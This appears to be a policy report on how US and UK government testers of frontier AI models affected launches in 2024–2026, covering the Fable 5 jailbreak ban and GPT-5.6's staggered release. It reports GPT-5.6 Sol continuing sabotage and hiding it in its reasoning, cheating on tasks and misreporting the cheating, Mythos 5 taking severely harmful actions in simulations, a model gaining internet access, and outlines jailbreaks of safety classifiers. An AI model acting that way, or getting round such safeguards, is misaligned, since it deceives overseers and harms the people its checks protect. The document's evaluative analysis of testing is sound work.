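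Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards had let nothing dangerous through. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tried eight other models on the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic described Amazon's technique as a way to get Fable 5 to do routine defensive work. The company's classifiers deliberately block some of that work as a safety margin around requests that would really help an attacker.

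These experiments are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what else the technique could have obtained. Answering Sacks would require trying the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do and seeing whether the classifiers stopped it. Anthropic stated that the technique had exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post describes no such test. The company's 12 June statement also mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, and the exploit code did not appear in its account until the 30 June post.

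Anthropic shared Amazon's report with an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and asking officials to lift the restrictions. But a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the ban would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

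The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon had found, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right to leave the model running while it investigated. A pause of a day or two would have been far less disruptive than the ban.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria:

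- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, since it apparently required little more than ordinary requests to review code. Officials and Anthropic could still have disagreed about the scores, but they would have been using the same criteria.

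### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. They later resumed, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as intense and daily.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on the same day, at the government's request.

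The version without hacking safeguards therefore returned before the version with them. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they could check a list of names but not hundreds of millions of public users.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In the other cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick announced on 30 June that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and withdrawn the controls. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

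CAISI's only well-documented role in the affair came during these weeks. Its researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. That wording is Anthropic's, as is the only account of the verdict. Without CAISI's report, readers can't tell which attacks its researchers tried, how long they had, or what reservations they expressed. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the case for an emergency ban looks weak, unless CAISI considered the particular flaw Amazon found serious in an otherwise good system.

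Still, because of the ban, the developer had to repair a known weakness, and a government tester examined the repaired version before the public regained access to the model. UK AISI had not managed to achieve this with GPT-5.5.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to help during the tests, report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power for government research. These terms go well beyond anything in the published British memoranda.

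Anthropic presented the promises as deeper cooperation with the government. But in his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter. Anthropic's cooperation with government testers is therefore no longer purely voluntary.

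### Why Amazon's report had more effect than UK AISI's

Public descriptions suggest that UK AISI's jailbreak was at least as serious as Amazon's. Amazon's researchers got a list of vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit. UK AISI's testers got answers about finding and exploiting flaws and sometimes several steps of an actual attack. thezvi wondered whether UK AISI's finding had contributed to the decision but presumed it had not, reasoning that Anthropic would have reacted very differently to a real universal jailbreak. No published account names UK AISI as the source of the US government's alarm.

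UK AISI and Amazon reported their findings to different people. UK AISI gave its result to Anthropic, which published it on page 66 of a system card more than 300 pages long and went ahead with the launch. Amazon's chief executive reported his company's result to the Treasury Secretary, and the model was offline the next day. Officials in Washington could have read UK AISI's result on Tuesday, but they did not act until Friday, after a major investor in Anthropic and several other companies had telephoned them.

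This is a poor way to decide which models to stop, and critics who agree on little else said so. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government now had a kill switch for every vulnerability that surfaced, whoever reported it. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of government oversight called export control the "least answerable instrument" available and noted that the White House had chosen a voluntary framework only ten days earlier. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued it undercut global safety and governance.

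Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress raised the most important objection for testing: developers may become less open with the government about their models. Anthropic let UK AISI attack its final safeguards and published the embarrassing result. If any jailbreak might now lead to a worldwide ban, the next developer has a reason to give testers less time or to describe their findings more vaguely.

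The threat could also have the opposite effect and push developers to cooperate more closely before launch. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't come forward.

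## Has a government test ever delayed a launch?

Nobody has publicly shown that a finding by UK AISI or CAISI made a developer postpone a launch. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved customers, and the public got the model 13 days later. Officials tested the model and OpenAI made changes to satisfy them, but neither side has published a finding that explains the wait.

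### What would count as proof

Four pieces of evidence would together show that a test had delayed a launch:

- the launch date the developer had planned before it saw the result;
- the finding itself;
- a later actual launch date;
- something that connects the finding to the change, such as a dated message in which the developer gives it as the reason.

The connection matters because launches slip for many other reasons, including software bugs, a shortage of computing power or a rival's announcement.

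Developers hide their launch schedules from competitors, so outsiders rarely know even the planned date, and developers can change it without anybody noticing. Developers and the institutes also keep most findings confidential, so a government test could delay a launch by a month without outsiders knowing.

Confidentiality would also hide the opposite case, in which an institute asked for another week and the developer refused. Neither would have much reason to announce it, because the developer would look reckless and the institute might lose access to the next model.

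The lack of reported delays is better evidence that delays are rare if a delay would be likely to become public. If there had been five delays, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, all five would stay secret about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If each had an even chance, all five would stay secret only about 3% of the time. The real chance is unknown, but it probably isn't tiny, because a developer could present a delay as proof that it takes safety seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised their 2025 repairs, even though this meant disclosing that government testers had broken their safeguards. The lack of reported delays is therefore some evidence that delays are rare, though not strong evidence.

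A delay built into the launch plan would leave no trace, because no date would slip. If a developer sets aside three weeks for government testing, the public may get the model three weeks later than it otherwise would.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI published a summary of the test results in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the day of general release.

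| UK AISI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks solved | 95.0% (± 9.8) | 85.0% (± 11.6) |
| Simulated attack on a company network, all 32 steps completed | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Newer simulated network with basic defences, step 21 of 23 reached | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Attempted cheating in hacking tests | 12% of samples | 15% of samples |
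| Length of maths task solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

GPT-5.5's score of 85% is well above the 66.7% and 71.4% published in April. OpenAI did not explain the rise, so the two columns are easier to compare with each other than with the older results.

Sol looks clearly better than GPT-5.5 at attacking the company network, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Irregular, a private security lab that also tested Sol, rated it equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. UK AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex than the ones it simulated.

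Early versions of Claude Mythos 5, a model the US government had just forced offline, had completed the same network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. By that measure, Sol was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

The results on safeguards were worse. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks, which jailbroken models don't always do.

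OpenAI let the testers read its monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and showed them in real time how its filters classified each message. A criminal wouldn't have this help and would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. OpenAI reported that it had mitigated every finding from four private testing organisations, which had had access since 3 June. For the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, it wrote only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" them, and did not report that the institute had confirmed the repairs. UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

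UK AISI also looked for sabotage and found no confirmed case in which Sol sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. When testers gave the model a scenario where sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In roughly three-quarters of those runs, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning without telling the user. Sol also sometimes cheated on tasks and played down the cheating in its summary, though monitors that could read its reasoning remained effective.

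None of these results amounts to advice against release, at least as OpenAI summarised them. OpenAI rated Sol High for hacking rather than Critical, the top level of its risk policy, partly because the model could not produce a working critical-severity exploit against the well-defended software in its tests.

### The request to stagger the release

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to begin its next model's release with a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Stan called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company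 to restrict a launch in advance.

Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati first reported the request in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, which also described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release. The agencies had not yet written the framework for these reviews promised in the 2 June order.

The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default because, it said, the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because it considered this the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked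 with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

Accounts of the approval process differ. OpenAI's announcement mentions partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like a notification, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the process involved sharing names and getting feedback. But Altman used the word "approving" in his memo, and the Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the customers (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government later refused to release 28 messages clearing trusted partners, the earliest of which dates from 25 June, the day before the preview. Approval therefore seems the more accurate word, although the list of withheld records does not connect the 25 June message to OpenAI.

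The government consented to a wide release on Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released all three models to the public on Thursday 9 July. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that the review ran through CAISI and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the agency's questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also took part.

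### What changed during the preview

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not describe them. He said federal reviewers raised concerns that OpenAI had to resolve (Quartz, 2026). This is the closest any developer has come to saying that a US government review altered a model before its general release. Outsiders cannot judge how much the concerns or changes mattered without knowing what they were.

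The differences between the July system card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, offer some clues. In July, OpenAI added to its summary that it was taking "a more conservative approach", and that Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It let users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Individuals in its programme for verified security professionals now had to turn on stronger account security to keep access to the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI also said it was taking further steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk countries.

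The restrictions on foreign access resemble what Lutnick had demanded of Anthropic two weeks before the preview, but OpenAI did not attribute them to the talks and may have planned some of the changes anyway. The performance of OpenAI's automatic monitoring system hardly changed on one published measure. It caught 81.6% of the risky hacking examples in OpenAI's evaluation in June and 80.6% in July.

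The June card's sections on hacking, alignment and safeguards contain no results from UK AISI. In the July card's sections on hacking and safeguards, OpenAI reported UK AISI's findings but none from CAISI, even though CAISI was reviewing the model for the US government. OpenAI did not date UK AISI's rounds of testing, so the jailbreaks may have come before the government's request or during the preview.

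### How long was the delay?

During the preview, OpenAI told users on its help pages that it had not announced a date for general availability, so it had no public launch date to miss.

OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described this as a request to delay the rollout. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June. If so, the request delayed public access by 13 days.

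But OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It said in its June announcement that it had chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because of the jump in capabilities and because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. According to Fortune, it planned two more weeks of human attacks on the safeguards. In the June card, it judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", and it did not judge them sufficient for general release until July. OpenAI may have written the June judgement to fit the launch it had agreed to. If it didn't, some of the 13 days would have passed even without a call from Washington.

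The best published forecast of the release date comes from Altman's memo, in which he hoped to release the model to the public a "couple of weeks later", as Quartz (2026) reported. The actual interval was just under two weeks. Whatever CAISI found during the preview apparently did not delay the release beyond what Altman had first expected. The wait seems to have come from the decision to hold a review rather than from its result.

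### Tests, alarm or politics?

A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House had been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities before officials asked OpenAI to restrict it. The source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown. The preview could have been a serious evaluation or just a demonstration. No official has cited a test score, a jailbreak or any other finding as the reason for the request.

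According to Quartz, the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. If so, the request was meant to allow time for those tests and could not have been a response to their results.

General alarm about hacking explains the request better than any particular test result does. Officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned in the spring that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, O'Brien reported. One of the two offices behind the request deals with cybersecurity. OpenAI linked the limited preview to the June order and said it had agreed to the phased rollout because the promised review process did not exist yet. The government might well have wanted to hold back any new model with Sol's abilities, whatever a particular test had found.

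This is harder to separate from politics. David Sacks, who co-leads the President's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the mood in Washington. He said Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", but allowed that there was some truth in the warning. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

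The June restrictions also covered OpenAI, which suggests they were not only a way to punish Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. Still, officials treated the two companies very differently. They gave Anthropic an order, backed by the threat of criminal penalties, three days after launch, but made a request to OpenAI and negotiated with it before launch. OpenAI's earlier contact with officials and better relations with them may each explain part of the difference. The request was also less voluntary than it sounded, because OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models offline and could not safely assume that it could refuse.

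UK AISI's jailbreaks probably did not determine the release date. When the government let OpenAI go ahead, the institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more. If release had required that UK AISI could no longer break the safeguards, OpenAI would not have met that condition on 9 July.

The crypto news site Forkast pointed to an inconsistency. The government had disabled Fable 5 because of a jailbreak but let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 broadly, even though UK AISI's findings suggested that GPT-5.6's jailbreaks might be more severe. The comparison is rough because the testers had different access to the two systems, and UK AISI had run out of time on Fable 5. But the institute could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a whole attack, while its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked for long agentic tasks. It is hard to find a single technical standard that would ban Fable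 5 and clear GPT-5.6. CAISI may have applied such a standard to the repaired versions of both models, but it has not published either assessment.

On this evidence, alarm about hacking is the most likely cause of the request, and the government's review probably led to some of the changes OpenAI made. The US government very likely delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 so that it could examine the model, but no published evidence shows that a test result delayed a launch.

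### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The administration continued to approve customers after GPT-5.6 went on general release. On 17 July CNBC reported that it was deciding which organisations could use restricted frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). It approved the partner lists of two programmes for defenders, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, under Gold Eagle, apparently the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

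The administration had already approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and about 20 customers for GPT-5.6, so Constantin's statement that the companies had made these decisions themselves until July is slightly oversimplified. In July, case-by-case approval seems to have become the normal procedure. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

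Gold Eagle is not known to have delayed a public launch, though it could delay access for a bank or a power company that is waiting for clearance. In Constantin's account, the officials are vetting customers, which doesn't require them to reach a conclusion about the model, so a customer's wait need not depend on the model's test results.

### The record since 2024

The two institutes first jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and published their report on 19 November. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, and published that report on 18 December. They found o1 roughly comparable to earlier models, except that it did better on hacking challenges involving cryptography.

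The first report came out four weeks after the model's launch, and the second came out 13 days after. The institutes did not report that either company had moved a launch date. The finding about Claude's safeguards might have justified a delay, but in 2024 testers could break the safeguards of every leading model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less capable of causing harm than the models of 2026, so Anthropic could reasonably have treated the result as unwelcome but normal.

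Counting delayed launches would miss some effects of government testing. In 2025 the institutes' test attacks led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their safeguards, but neither company reported that the repairs delayed a launch.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, with UK AISI's testing unfinished. The developers themselves disclosed the state of the testing, so these cases are good evidence that an incomplete or worrying test did not stop a launch. They don't rule out a short delay earlier in the process.

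Public statements also leave it unclear whether a government test has ever delayed a launch. British ministers decline to say which models UK AISI is testing, so a delay caused by a British test would probably become public only if the developer disclosed it.

People close to Anthropic say officials did not object to Fable 5's release date, which suggests that American testing did not delay that launch. After the Fable 5 affair, people in Washington demanded that Mythos-level models go through the government first, without citing any test that had changed a release date. Altman said his talks with officials led to many changes to GPT-5.6, but he did not say that a test result had moved its release.

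### When developers hold back by themselves

Developers have restricted or paused their own models, and it would be easy to mistake these decisions for the effect of government testing.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. UK AISI's tests supported the decision, but there is no public evidence that they caused it. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale after a similar result from the same institute, which suggests that the companies' own judgement mattered more than the score. Neowin reported that OpenAI then offered a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure and gave thousands of verified developers broader access to its security tools.

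OpenAI's pauses later in the year had more to do with events inside the company. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access during the company's own research. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and neither has any known connection to a finding by UK AISI or CAISI. Either pause may have delayed a later launch, but the effect can't be measured without the planned launch dates.

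Government testers can still influence a developer's own decision to pause. Their earlier findings may make its staff more cautious, or managers may expect trouble from officials if they continue. Outsiders would find this influence almost impossible to prove.

### The cases side by side

The table separates changes to models or their safeguards from changes to launch dates. The last column rates the evidence about launch dates.

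| Case | Finding | Change made | Effect on the date | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Public jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases | None reported | None reported | Weak, since the planned date is unknown |
| o1, December 2024 | Roughly comparable to earlier models, better at cryptography challenges | None reported | None reported | Weak, for the same reason |
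| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, summer 2025 | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses from UK AISI | OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | None reported | Good for the repairs, weak for the date |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Jailbreaks, including a universal one | Anthropic patched and partly redesigned its filters | None reported | Good for the repairs, weak for the date |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Record hacking ability | Anthropic restricted access | No general release in April | Strong that access was limited, none that a government test was the cause |
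| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Universal jailbreak after six hours | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify them | OpenAI launched without waiting for verification | Strong, from OpenAI's own system card |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak | None reported before launch | Launched during testing, then suspended by order after Amazon's report | Strong that UK AISI's unfinished test did not stop the launch |
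| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round from UK AISI; CAISI's findings unpublished | "Many changes", mostly undescribed | About 13 days between the preview and general release | Fairly strong that the government caused a delay, weak that a test result did |
| OpenAI's pauses, August–October 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access, in the September case | OpenAI paused some training, and in September also evaluation | Unknown | No known link to a government test |

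## What happens when access or publication is withdrawn?

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without first letting UK AISI test it, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had examined them. Three months earlier, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. The institutes can see models and publish findings only while developers and governments let them, so none of this required anyone to break a contract or pass a law.

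### Developers that kept models back

Some developers withheld models from government testers long before a government asked them to. In spring 2024, about six months after the Bletchley Park summit, four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the British institute test them first. Anthropic had released its latest models that March and had not yet let the institute test any model before release.

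Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the institute on how such testing might work, but called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

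None of the three had broken a written promise, because the summit's official record had not committed them to provide any particular model. Anthropic and OpenAI soon agreed to testing, and by the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before launch. Joint testing also addresses part of Clegg's complaint, because two governments can use the same round of tests. Meta still has no published testing agreement with either institute.

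The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly about publication. Google opened the model to users as an experimental release in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. Its reply left unclear whether they did so before or after the launch.

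Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported a wider worry among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through "a novel way to release new models". A developer that promises to do something by the time of release, and also decides what counts as a release, can make a model public, call it something other than a release, and do the promised work later.

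### The White House request of September 2026

On 10 September 2026, eWeek, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall. Mythos 5.1 is the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, which is generally available. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

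The likely explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Politico understood that Anthropic was complying, but the date of the request is not public, so it isn't certain that the request came before Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

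Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim of the request was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This argument is serious because a model that finds unknown software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each extra organisation that holds the model, especially a version without safeguards, is another place it could leak from.

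A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their general release earlier in the year. American officials may have insisted on testing first each time without excluding UK AISI, but UK AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. eWeek pointed out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, and UK AISI had still tested it.

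The July incident may have been the deciding factor. Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations from the institute's own test systems, which would give a cautious official a reason to keep its successor off those systems. No official is known to have cited this.

Britain also lost less because of the incident. In early September UK AISI was still pausing its riskiest hacking evaluations, so it probably couldn't have run them on Mythos 5.1 even with full access. It could still have attacked the safeguards and studied the model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI was well placed to check whether the improvement was real because it had recorded the original misconduct.

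Excluding British testers on security grounds also harms the United States. British banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, and an ally that can't examine a model can't prepare for it. The US government would lose a good tester too. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, but judging by the published results, UK AISI was the tester there was least reason to exclude.

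On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported that UK AISI would not get access to the new models. Customers could already use these three, so if the request covered them, its main effect would have been to deny British testers the special versions that customers never see.

### The British response and the reversal

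The British government said little in public. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. Neither Anthropic nor the government said that the relationship was over.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Butcher describes the original request as an order, but earlier reports said officials had asked for this. He also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could see again, although Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients of the request.

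*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described a reversal that let developers share models early again without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Permission to share a model doesn't oblige a developer to do so, and the October reports did not show that any testing had restarted.

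Testing restarted in at least one case. UK AISI had not seen Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, but its study of AI monitoring, published on 2 December, included a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It is not public how long the institute had the model or whether American testers had to finish first.

Butcher called the reversal "a big win for the UK". It was a success for Narayan, but it put the institute back where it had been in August, with no more right to a model than before. The measures Narayan planned to announce on 12 October would help Britain withstand attacks, but would not require an American developer to show UK AISI a model. They included tighter duties on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, more help for businesses from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the use of frontier AI to defend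 government departments.

### What a tester loses by arriving after launch

Testers who get access only after launch can still find flaws, and they have the advantage of testing the model people are using. CAISI made its main attacks on ChatGPT Agent after release, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. But somebody could have exploited them before then, and a developer is less likely to rebuild a safeguard from scratch once customers depend on the product.

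Late testers may also get less material. eWeek reported that government researchers working with Anthropic in 2025 received early versions of the safeguards, classifier data and internal security information. The public can't buy any of these. UK AISI could have tested the safeguards from outside with an ordinary Fable 5.1 account, but it would have learned little about what Mythos 5.1 could do without them.

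When governments test a model one after another, the second is more likely to start late, even if nobody intends to exclude it. Suppose a developer sets aside 21 days for outside testing. If American and British teams test at the same time, each has 21 days. If the Americans go first and take 14, the British have a week left, which is enough for UK AISI's quick automated tests but not for the weeks of expert work that should follow a worrying result. If the American review runs over by a week, the British can't start until launch day.

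Timing matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published it on 17 July. It found that the model's safeguards let it help develop software exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models used for comparison. By then, anyone could have downloaded the weights and made a copy without the safeguards.

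The institutes were faster with Kimi K3. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack systems, and that it completed their 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

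That left up to four days in which Moonshot could have reconsidered. To work that quickly, the institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests and based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### CAISI stops reporting on American models

UK AISI had temporarily lost access to a model, while CAISI kept its access but lost much of its freedom to publish its findings. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the President's 2 June order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later made the request about UK AISI.

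The Journal's sources linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results with other agencies.

The centre's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after the June directive. NIST has since issued, under the centre's new name, practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to evaluating uplift from AI, which is open for public comment until February 2027. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

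CAISI's known model assessments since June all concern Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report compares that model with American ones but does not name them in its text. The best two American models completed the simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts, which matches the scores Anthropic and OpenAI had published for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can learn from CAISI that a Chinese model's safeguards are weak, but they have to rely on the companies or the British for the same information about an American model.

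### The case for secrecy

From a detailed report on a strong model, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service can learn what the model is good at, where its safeguards are weak and whether it is worth stealing. A government that is still repairing its own systems has reason to withhold that information, and tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons can't be published in full.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted part of this argument when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter of 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he acknowledged the danger that adversaries will steal or sabotage American technology, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests, and that its work on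 DeepSeek had warned businesses away from an insecure Chinese product.

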